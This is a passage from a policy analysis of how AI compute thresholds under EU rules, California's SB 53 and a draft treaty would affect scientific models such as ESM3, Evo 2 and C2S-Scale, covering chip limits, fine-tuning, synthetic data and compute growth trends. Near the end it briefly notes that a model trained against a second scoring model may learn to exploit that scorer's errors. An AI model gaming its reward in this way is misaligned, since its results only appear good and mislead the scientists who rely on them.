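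### What smaller and existing models could do

How much a cap would hold back science depends partly on how well smaller models can do the same work. The best evidence comes from Hayes and colleagues, who tested three sizes of ESM3 on 46 design tasks. Each task specified the positions of the atoms that hold a particular small molecule, and the model had to design a protein around them. A task counted as solved if at least one of 128 designs placed the atoms accurately and seemed likely to fold properly, according to a separate prediction model. The researchers then tuned each model on pairs of better and worse designs and repeated the test.

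| Version of ESM3 | Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks solved before tuning | Tasks solved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | up to 2.7 × 10²¹ | 9.5% | 18.8% |
| Medium | 2.47 × 10²² | 19.0% | 37.4% |
| Large | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 26.8% | 65.5% |

The tuned medium version solved more tasks than the untuned large one, though its main training run used about 1/43 as much compute. But the large version gained more from tuning and, once tuned, solved far more tasks than the tuned medium one.

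These results also give a rough estimate of how much a compute cap would have lowered ESM3's score. If the score after tuning rises by an equal amount each time compute doubles between the medium and large versions, a version trained with exactly 10²⁴ FLOP would solve about 65% of the tasks, almost the same as the actual large version. One trained with 10²³ FLOP would solve about 48%. The second figure is uncertain because the estimate relies on only two data points, but the loss at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably be small.

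ESM3's best-known result, a new fluorescent protein, came from the medium version before tuning. Hayes and colleagues used the model to generate tens of thousands of candidates and tested 88 in the laboratory. One was very different from known fluorescent proteins and about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that design, they generated and tested a second batch and found a protein about as bright as natural ones. The medium version's training compute was one-fortieth of the cap, but its developers would still have needed approval to train it under the draft treaty.

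The evidence for Evo 2 is less direct. The Arc Institute's review of the model's first year reports usage but doesn't compare the accuracy of the two main sizes. Users sent more than 6 million online requests to the 40B version and more than 2 million to the 7B version. This suggests that many users valued the larger model, but they may also have used it online because it is hard to run on their own computers.

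The compact model that researchers trained to imitate Evo 2 predicted how DNA folds better than existing models did. But it learned partly from Evo 2, so its success doesn't show that a small model could have learned as much from the raw data.

Under the draft treaty, scientists could keep using Evo 2, since the cap applies to new training. They could also fine-tune the 40B version without approval if they used less than 10²² FLOP, which is enough to process about 41 billion nucleotides, or 13 human genomes. With approval, the limit would be ten times higher.

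Many projects need far less compute. For the virus designs, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA. One pass through 10,000 such genomes would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, even with the 40B version. Biologists could continue this kind of work under the treaty, but they couldn't train a successor to Evo 2 at the same scale without an exemption.

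### The limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty also regulates chips, which could affect scientists whose models are far below the cap. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor their use. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000.

Together, 16 H100s have a peak speed of 15,840 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation they perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. The table shows how long they would take to train several models and how powerful the original hardware was.

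| Model | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation | Original hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 2 days | 9 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 5 to 6 days | 8 |
| AIFS | 1 to 9 days | 20 |
| AlphaEarth Foundations | 20 days | 142 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 73 days | 81 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 3 years | 242 |
| ESM3, large | 5 years | not published |
| Evo 2, 40B | 11 years | more than 2,000 |

Scher and colleagues chose the limit so that people could reach 10²² FLOP on unmonitored chips but would find 10²⁴ FLOP impractical. They calculate that reaching 10²² FLOP would take 7.3 days and reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit. With 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the times would be 18 days and five years.

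Some scientific models would take longer to train than the table shows because they use chips inefficiently. GraphCast's original chips ran at about 5% utilisation. At that rate, training it on 16 H100s would take 16 days instead of two.

The chip limit could apply to some models that the compute thresholds don't catch, such as AIFS, the European weather centre's model. Training AIFS took less than 10²² FLOP, so its developers would not have needed approval for the run. But they used 64 A100 chips, which are equivalent to about 20 H100s and would have to be in a monitored facility. The same requirement would apply to three ordinary servers with eight H100s each if a university kept them in the same building.

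The drafters also say that the rule covers every supercomputer. That would include Italy's Leonardo, where a group used less than 10²¹ FLOP to train a version of GraphCast adapted to the ocean. The monitoring could include cameras, resident inspectors, and limits on the speed and number formats of the chips. If inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch off the AI chips. That could also interrupt conventional simulations on the same machine, including those that produce training data for weather and materials models.

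Scientists could still use more than 16 chips under the limit. With approval for the run, a team in a monitored facility could train a model like AlphaFold 3 in about three weeks. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too great a burden, because many researchers already use rented chips remotely.

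## What happens when a scientific tool is built on a general language model?

Whether such a tool exceeds a threshold depends on whether the general model's training counts towards its total. C2S-Scale 27B, which interprets data on single cells, is a fine-tuned version of Google's language model Gemma 2. Training Gemma 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as training Evo 2. One pass through the biological data took at most about a tenth as much compute as training Gemma 2, and possibly far less than 1%. The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold apply to the general model's training and the added training combined. Under MIRI's draft treaty, only the added training would count if the general model already existed when the treaty took effect.

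### From Galactica to C2S-Scale

Meta trained its science model Galactica from scratch, so all of the compute went into a model meant for scientists. Starting from an existing general model is usually cheaper. Epoch AI describes an early example from 2023, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions about proteins so that users could request a protein by describing it in words.

C2S-Scale, which Yale University and Google released in 2025, applies this idea to cells. Biologists can measure how active each gene is in an individual cell, which gives thousands of numbers per cell. Rizvi, Levine and colleagues turn these numbers into a "cell sentence", a list of the genes' names from most to least active (*Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, 2025). Little information is lost, because a simple formula based on a gene's place in the list accounts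 for 85% of the variation in measured activity. The language model's design stays the same (van Dijk and Perozzi, *Teaching machines the language of biology*, 2025). The model may also have already learned something about the genes from the text it was first trained on.

The team trained the model on more than 50 million human and mouse cells, along with labels and the abstracts of related papers. Training included 12 kinds of task, such as naming a cell's type or writing a plausible cell sentence for a given tissue. The model did better than GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama at describing groups of cells and answering questions about them. It was competitive with specialised models such as scGPT and Geneformer at naming cell types, but not clearly better. This suggests that the underlying general model helps most when the answer must be in words.

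### The compute behind C2S-Scale

Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives both numbers needed for the rule of 6. The largest version has 27.2 billion parameters and processed 13 trillion tokens:

6 × 27.2 × 10⁹ parameters × 13 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

About 1.2 billion of those parameters are in a lookup table for words. They belong in the count because Gemma 2 also uses this table to produce its output, which, unlike a lookup, takes arithmetic.

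The compute for the biological training is much less certain. Rizvi and colleagues describe a dataset of over 1 billion tokens, and one pass through 1 billion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But 1 billion tokens would be only about 20 per cell, while vandijklab's *C2S-Scale-Gemma-27B model card* recommends at least 200 genes per cell sentence. The model therefore probably processed far more tokens.

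The team arranged the data into 150 million training examples, and the models accept up to 8,192 tokens at a time. If every example had been that long, one pass through the data would have taken 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. With an average of 1,000 tokens per example, it would have taken 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1% of Gemma 2's compute.

### The same tool under different rules

| Rule | What counts | C2S-Scale 27B (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
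|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Gemma 2 and the added training | 2.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Below, headroom 4.3 to 4.7 |
| EU, one-third test | Added training | 1.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.0 × 10²³ | 7.1 × 10²³ | Below |
| California, SB 53 | Gemma 2 and the added training | 2.1 to 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | Below, headroom 43 to 47 |
| Draft treaty | Added training | 1.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.0 × 10²³ | 10²² (approval), 10²³ (ban) | Uncertain |

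**European Union.** Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who builds on an existing model's parameters must count the compute used to train them when checking whether the new model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. C2S-Scale's total is well below that. But Evo 2 falls outside the rules for general-purpose models most clearly because it doesn't generate text, and C2S-Scale does. To keep C2S-Scale outside those rules, its developers would have to argue that it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

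As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Gemma 2, that would mean training on more than 4.3 trillion additional tokens. Even then, the new provider's documentation would only have to cover the modification. The Commission says few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

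If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't. The second figure is about a twentieth of the limit for Gemma 2, so a developer that keeps its model's compute secret can make the rule stricter for scientists who build on that model. The test doesn't apply to original providers. Google made Gemma 2 and helped develop C2S-Scale, so the test is more relevant to a university that fine-tunes Gemma 2 on its own.

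**California.** SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to the original model's total, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The law has no equivalent of the one-third test. If a biologist fine-tuned a model that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the result would also be above the threshold, however short the fine-tuning was. It is less clear whether the biologist would count as having trained a frontier model, especially if the new version could do only a few tasks.

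The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat the training of C2S-Scale as post-training, because it starts from an existing model. For one pass through all 150 million training examples, the developers would need approval if the examples averaged more than about 410 tokens, and the run would be illegal if they averaged more than about 4,100.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. Only Scher and colleagues' proposal bans post-training above a specific number of FLOP. Their limit is the same for all models, so it allows less extra training for larger ones. A scientist could train Gemma 2 on about 610 billion more tokens, but could train a model with ten times as many active parameters on only 61 billion more. The Commission chose a relative limit partly to avoid treating models of different sizes differently.

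The draft treaty's limits apply to each training run, and Article IV doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, a laboratory could split a long fine-tuning project into runs below 10²² FLOP and avoid needing approval.

Once the treaty was in force, no one could train a new general model like Gemma 2 without an exemption, because Gemma 2's training compute is more than twice the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scientists would have to keep building on older models or on new ones below the cap.

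### When the scientific training is large

Some scientific language models get far more additional training than C2S-Scale probably did. One is Intern-S1, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in 2025. It works with scientific data such as molecular structures as well as with text and images. According to the developers' technical report, *Intern-S1* (2025), the model has 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active for each token. Its developers trained it on 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific:

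6 × 28 × 10⁹ active parameters × 5 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The tool builds on a version of Alibaba's language model Qwen3 with 22 billion active parameters. Training that model on about 36 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training added 18%, bringing the total to about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That total is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and the added share is below the one-third threshold. Under the draft treaty, however, the added training would be more than eight times the limit for post-training.

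### Does computation spent on making data count?

Scientific models often learn from computer-generated data, and generating it can take more computation than the training. The table shows how the three sets of rules treat that computation. The EU column applies only to the 10²⁵ threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

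| Computation | EU guidelines | California, SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions by an AI model, kept private | Counts, including discarded predictions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Predictions by an AI model, published | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate | Doesn't count | Not mentioned | A separate training run |
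| Physics simulations | No explicit rule | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Producing data doesn't change any parameters, so it probably wouldn't count towards the FLOP limits. But Scher and colleagues include data generation in their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. The treaty's agency could therefore still use its list of approved techniques to control how developers make data.

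AlphaFold 2 partly learned from its own predictions. Its developers first trained a version on protein structures determined by experiment. They used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new version from scratch on both sets. Under the EU's rules, the compute used for the predictions would count toward the threshold if the developers kept the predictions private. It would probably add little, since the final training went through about 11.5 million examples and each took more compute than a prediction. Training the first version may have taken as much compute as training the second, but it would probably not count, because the Commission excludes the training of a model whose output is used to teach another.

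The rule on private data would make a large difference for AlphaProof. The compute used for its failed proof attempts and for translating problems into Lean would both count, for a total of nearly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation.

The rules are also unclear about distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the basis of a smaller version of C2S-Scale, to match a larger model's predictions for each of 8 trillion tokens. The smaller model's training took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, as *Gemma 2* implies, generating the predictions took about the same amount of compute. The Commission excludes the larger model's training from the smaller model's total, but the predictions might count as private synthetic data, which would roughly double that total.

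Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. In Google's test of a 2-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7 with the same number of training tokens. Scientists might use it to improve models that must stay below a compute cap.

For materials and chemistry models, most of the computation can go into quantum-mechanical simulations. OMol25, one of the datasets used to train Meta's UMA, took about 6 billion processor-core hours to produce. On the rough assumption that each core averaged 10 billion FLOP per second, the total was about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting this as training compute would put every model trained on the full dataset, however small, above the draft treaty's threshold for approval.

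The Commission's guidelines don't make clear whether such simulations count. Developers should generally include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which could include simulations. But the rule on synthetic data mentions only the "forward passes" (runs of a neural network) used to generate it. Meta has published OMol25, so its simulations would probably fall under the exemption for public data anyway. The same applies to ERA5, the public weather data used to train GraphCast. If a company ran simulations privately and trained a general model on the results, it would be unclear whether the simulations counted.

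The choice of rule will matter more if developers rely increasingly on generated data. Erben and colleagues point out that synthetic data and self-play, in which a model practises against itself, make it harder to separate training a model from using it. They recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to updating a released model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

### Science done by general models themselves

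General models now also produce scientific results without first being turned into specialised tools. The clearest examples are in mathematics.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

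On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that resolves the invariant subspace problem. Operators are rules for transforming the points of a space. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from trivial cases. An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

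On the same day, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reports that a team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Gemini 4 is a general model, whereas two years earlier the company had used a specialised system, AlphaProof, for Olympiad problems.

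A cap on training compute would directly affect this kind of work. The three companies' models almost certainly used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, since even the open general models of 2025 did. Scher and colleagues give figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

C2S-Scale is an example from laboratory science, though it is based on a fairly small general model rather than a frontier one. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the molecules that would reveal them. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, describe a search for a drug that would make cells display more of these molecules only where low levels of interferon, an immune signal, were already present. The team had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs with and without that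 signal.

One of its predictions was silmitasertib, a drug with no previously reported effect of this kind. The researchers tested it on a type of human cell absent from the model's training data. The drug alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon had a modest one, but together they increased the display by roughly 50%. This laboratory experiment on cells doesn't show that the drug would help patients. Azizi and Perozzi say that their smaller models could not detect that the drug's effect depended on context.

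Under the draft treaty, scientists could keep using all of these general models, just as they could keep using Evo 2. They could also try to get better results by writing better prompts, connecting the models to other software or running them for longer on a problem. These methods don't change a model's parameters, so they don't count as training. But developers could not train stronger general models above the cap, and discoveries that needed such models would be delayed.

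The loss to science would therefore depend on when a cap took effect. If the draft treaty had taken effect when Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025, mathematicians could still have used the general models of that time, but the models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 would probably not exist. If it took effect now, those models would remain, but outsiders could use Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's internal models only if the companies gave them access.

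A carve-out for science would be harder to design for general models than for a DNA model. Scher and colleagues intend carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI, but a general model that could prove harder theorems would probably also be better at many other tasks, including AI research. The treaty is meant to stop that kind of progress.

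## Is scientific training compute growing towards the thresholds?

Scientific training compute is growing, but probably more slowly than before 2021. Evo 2 has held the published record for biology since February 2025. If the trend that Epoch AI measured had continued, a biology model would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP around spring 2026, but no published model is known to have done so. One will still likely reach it within a few years, because a well-funded laboratory could do so with a single training run.

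### Two measurements of the trend

Epoch AI's first estimate of growth in training compute, from early 2024, used 46 biological sequence models from 2018 to 2023. The models varied so much in size that a single trend line fitted them badly, so Epoch AI left out the smallest in each 12-month period. Because it had no principled way to choose the cut-off, it tried dropping the bottom 20%, 30% and 40%. Training compute grew 8.7- to 10.4-fold a year, depending on the cut-off. Compute for language models grew about as fast over the same period, while compute for frontier models of all kinds grew about fivefold a year.

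A year later, *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described a different trend, with rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a slowdown after that. A more detailed analysis by Epoch AI separates biological sequence models, such as ESM3, from specialised models, such as AlphaFold. It includes only models that ranked among the top four in their category by training compute when they were released. Of the 361 models in the dataset, 163 had compute estimates, and this rule left 18 sequence models and 17 specialised ones.

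The analysts then estimated when growth changed pace. The best fit was May 2021 for sequence models and May 2022 for specialised ones. After those dates, compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year for sequence models and 2.2 a year for specialised ones. The table shows how these rates change if the analysis includes only the largest model, or only the ten largest, at each date.

| Models included at each date | Sequence models, recent growth per year | Specialised models, recent growth per year |
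|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Largest 4 | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Largest 10 | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

The ranges in brackets come from drawing random samples of the same models 1,000 times and repeating the fit. They are wide because there are few models. The method requires at least five models on each side of the break, so the recent trend for sequence models is based on at most 13. With the largest ten models, training compute appears to grow faster for specialised models than for sequence models, but the range for specialised models runs from shrinking by more than two-thirds a year to growing 22-fold.

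The slowdown isn't certain either. The analysts compared a trend line with a break to one without, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The line with a break scored better in both categories, but the line without one scored better in some of the random samples. Epoch AI doubts that missing models explain the slowdown, since very large training runs usually attract attention. That is a fair argument for published models, but drug companies may not announce the models they build for themselves.

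Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is faster than either of the later study's main estimates for scientific models. If that difference persists, scientific models will fall further behind frontier language models even as they approach a fixed threshold.

### Extending the trends

The time a model type needs to reach a threshold depends on its current headroom and its growth rate:

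Years to threshold = log(headroom) ÷ log(growth per year)

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is 4.4 times Evo 2's training compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 3.7 a year from Evo 2's level, it would reach the threshold in log 4.4 ÷ log 3.7, or about 1.1 years. The next table applies this formula to Evo 2 and to AlphaFold 3, which appeared in May 2024, using the central growth rates and both ends of their ranges.

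| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches 10²⁵ FLOP | Reaches 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.0 | Spring 2027 | Summer 2030 |
| Evo 2 | 3.7 | Spring 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Evo 2 | 6.0 | End of 2025 | Spring 2027 |
| Evo 2, at the rate in the 2024 study | 9 | Autumn 2025 | Late 2026 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.1 | 2082 | 2106 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 2.2 | 2031 | 2034 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7.4 | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

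The dates for AlphaFold 3 span more than half a century, so they are of little use as a forecast. The central estimate also puts specialised models at the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2028.

Epoch AI's studies don't cover weather models, but Google DeepMind's series gives a rough idea of how fast their training compute is growing. If the chips ran at 40% utilisation for both models, compute grew by 1.6 to 2.1 times a year in the roughly two and a half years between the first GraphCast paper and FGN. Using the direct count of GraphCast's operations would give 3.7 to 5 times a year, but that compares figures from two different methods. If compute doubled every year, a successor to FGN would reach 10²⁵ FLOP around 2033. Two models are very little evidence for a trend, so this is only a guess at roughly how long it would take.

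### No known crossing in 2026

The largest newer biology run with a published compute figure trained the largest of the EDEN DNA models, which the company Basecamp Research announced in January 2026. The company says the run took 1.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,008 Nvidia chips, 13% less compute than Evo 2. It compares this to "GPT-4 class models", but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 11 times as much. The EDEN run would have exceeded the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

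Biohub's ESMFold2, from May 2026, doesn't set a new compute record either. It builds on a language model that the same team unveiled in 2024, as Scientific American notes, and that model used about a ninth of Evo 2's compute. When the Evo 2 paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, the press release *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026) still called it the largest foundation model for biology. In October, *RAGenome* (2026), a paper on DNA models that handle long sequences, also described Evo 2 as the latest step in scaling up such models.

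From xTrimoPGLM-100B in mid-2023 to December 2026, the published record for training compute rose by a factor of 3.6, or about 1.5 times a year. That is below the low end of Epoch AI's range for sequence models. But the record rises in jumps, so the rate depends heavily on when it is measured. If a laboratory published a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP next month, the rate would rise to 2.2 times a year.

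Training compute can rise sharply from one model to the next. Evo 2 used about 180 times as much as Evo 1, which the Arc Institute had introduced only a year earlier. The increase was possible because a partnership with Nvidia gave the institute access to the chips, according to Nvidia. A trend line through 18 models can't predict when another such partnership will form.

If training compute again grew 3.7 times a year, starting now from Evo 2's level, a biology model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2029.

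### Why more compute may not help

In February 2026, Epoch AI judged that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than compute does. This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The other evidence mostly supports it, though that evidence varies by type of data.

Experimentally determined protein structures are the scarcest type of training data. According to Epoch AI, the Protein Data Bank held about 213,000 at the start of 2024, 6.5% more than a year earlier. At that rate, it would hold about 340,000 by 2031, the central estimate for when a specialised model will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That model would use 250 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 3, but the archive would be only about 1.6 times as large as in 2024.

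Sequences are far more plentiful, because machines can read DNA quickly and computers can translate it into proteins. But a larger training run needs more of them to use its compute well. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how many in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*. The team, from the same institutions that developed xTrimoPGLM-100B, trained more than 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. For each of seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, they looked for the combination of model size and amount of data that gave the fewest errors.

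The answer depends on what the model learns to do. If it predicts the next amino acid, a tenfold budget calls for a model about four times as large and three times as much data. If it fills in hidden amino acids, as ESM3 does, the model should be six times as large and the data should grow by only 70%. Extending these formulas to the regulatory thresholds gives the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting the next amino acid |
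|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 260 billion parameters, 0.7 trillion tokens | 94 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁵ | 1.6 trillion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 360 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ | 9.3 trillion parameters, 1.9 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion parameters, 11 trillion tokens |

The roughly 7 billion protein sequences known in 2024 contain about 1.4 to 2 trillion amino acids. A next-token model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need two to three times that much data. A model trained to fill in missing amino acids with the same compute would have enough data, but it would have 1.6 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as ESM3, and few biologists could run it. These estimates extrapolate up to five orders of magnitude beyond the compute budgets used to fit the formulas, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the formulas may change with more than 200 billion tokens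 or with different data. The table is therefore best read as showing the direction, not exact values.

The same formulas imply that a developer would need 35% to 73% more protein data every year to keep pace with compute growth of 3.7 times a year. MGnify, a large database of proteins from environmental samples, grew by 20% between 2022 and 2023. That rate would support compute growth of only 1.5 to 2.2 times a year, which happens to be close to the recent pace of the published record.

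Developers can repeat data instead, but with limited benefit. Meta trained its ESM-2 models on the same sequences about 45 times, and enlarging the model from 3 billion to 15 billion parameters improved it only marginally. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a similar dataset, it began to memorise the sequences and got worse at predicting new ones. They solved this by adding hundreds of millions of proteins from soil, seawater and other environments. A plateau can therefore be caused by a particular dataset and overcome with a better one.

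More sequences don't always make a protein model more accurate, however. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, studied 14 versions of a protein model, each trained on a different year's edition of the database UniRef100, from 2011 to 2024. They compared each version's predictions of the effects of mutations with 213 sets of laboratory measurements. Accuracy went up and down over the years, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. One reason may be that new entries increasingly resemble old ones.

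Laboratory measurements helped much more. The best version's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with the measured effects. After the team trained a simple additional model on 10% of the measurements, the correlation on the rest was 0.52. That gain is probably overstated, because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and test data. In stricter tests that kept the positions separate, accuracy still rose with more measurements. The team also compared four experiments that had measured nearly the same mutations in beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to penicillin. Training on one experiment and testing on the others gave a correlation of about 0.6 with every version of the model. Without those measurements, the model needed sequences collected up to about 2020 to do as well.

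Spinner and colleagues think a model whose accuracy still depends so much on which sequences it sees hasn't reached saturation, so they don't conclude that protein data has run out. Their models were small, with about 120 million parameters. Each was trained only once, so some of the variation in the results may be due to chance. The study is better evidence that the type of data matters than that large models have reached a limit.

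Making models larger does seem to have stopped improving results on some tasks. Without task-specific training, xTrimoPGLM-100B was no better than a far smaller ESM-2 model at predicting the effects of mutations. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, describes similar problems with DNA models, based partly on interviews with experts. In one benchmark from November 2025, general DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and finding the mutations that change it, although fine-tuning might close the gap.

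Weather modellers have a detailed historical record, but each new year adds less than 3% to GraphCast's training data. Satellites and weather stations can supply additional observations, but nobody can measure the weather of 1950 with modern instruments.

### Why developers may keep scaling

Despite these limits, larger training runs reduce errors in most of the studies that have measured the effect of scale. Ten times as much compute lowers a protein model's prediction error by 6% to 8%, according to Cheng and colleagues' formulas. Small reductions in this measure can go with large gains on practical tasks, as they have in language models. EvolutionaryScale found that the structural information in its ESMC models improved predictably with compute over several orders of magnitude, in line with projections from smaller runs.

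The clearest evidence for weather models comes from Yu and colleagues, who spent more than 430,000 chip-hours training five types of model under the same conditions. They trained every model on weather data for 1979 to 2020, at the same resolution, then used it to make six-hour forecasts for 2021. They varied the number of parameters, the shape of the network and the length of training.

All five models improved steadily as they processed more examples. According to the fitted curves, processing ten times as many would reduce the forecast error of Microsoft's Aurora by a factor of 3.2 and that of GraphCast by a factor of 2.3. For a fixed amount of compute, training for longer generally helped more than using a larger model. Yu and colleagues count repeated examples as additional data, so within the range they tested, developers could keep improving a model by training it for longer on the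 same 42 years of weather records.

These curves can't continue forever, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small uncertainties in the starting conditions eventually ruin any forecast. The study also measured errors only six hours ahead, and what reduces those errors may help less with a ten-day forecast.

Even this large study was far below the thresholds. Its experiments would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total if all the chips had been H100s running at peak speed, and the real total must have been much lower. Slow computation also makes very large weather runs harder. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, 1,000 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP with Aurora, but more than 30 years with GraphCast.

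DNA models have more room to grow, because genomes contain far more data than the proteins they encode. The first Evo model was trained on 300 billion nucleotides and could process 131,072 at a time. Evo 2 was trained on about 30 times as many and can process eight times as many at once. Longer inputs are useful because a stretch of DNA can control a distant gene, but they also raise the compute needed per nucleotide.

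Better designs could offset some of that. *dnaHNet* (2026) presents a DNA model that groups letters into larger units as it reads. For a sequence of a million letters, it needs 3.9 times fewer FLOP than a model of the type used for Evo 2. In experiments of up to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it also gained more from extra compute, while the standard transformer gained the least. But *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, by the developers of EDEN, compared designs at up to 7 billion parameters and found that the transformer improved most with size. These results conflict, so it would be unwise to predict the benefits of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP from experiments a hundred thousand times smaller.

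The EDEN team also found that its model improved faster with size when trained on Basecamp Research's own collection than on OpenGenome2, the dataset behind Evo 2. Based on the published exponents, a tenfold increase in scale would cut errors by about 12% with the company's data and 10% with OpenGenome2. Basecamp Research sells access to the results of its collecting, so an independent test would be useful, but the finding that better data increases the benefit of additional compute fits the evidence from proteins.

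Developers can also use other models to produce training data. Biohub reports that its ESM Atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. That is about 5,000 times as many as biologists had determined by experiment by 2024. ESMFold2 learned partly from structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, according to Latent Space's podcast notes, *ESM*. Such data can fill gaps in the experimental record, but a model trained on predictions may learn their mistakes. AlphaFold 2, for example, tends to predict antibody structures poorly because it relies on comparisons with related proteins, which antibodies often lack.

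Reinforcement learning could use much more compute, as it did for AlphaProof. In mathematics, a computer can check millions of attempted proofs without human help, but testing a new protein or drug usually requires a laboratory, which is slower and more expensive. In a recent project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory, a large number for a laboratory but far fewer than the roughly 80 million problems AlphaProof had to practise on. The experts NTI consulted expect that in two to five years, models will learn from continuous cycles of design and testing. Until then, developers can use a second model to score the designs, though the model being trained may learn to exploit the second model's errors.

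### New money for data and machines

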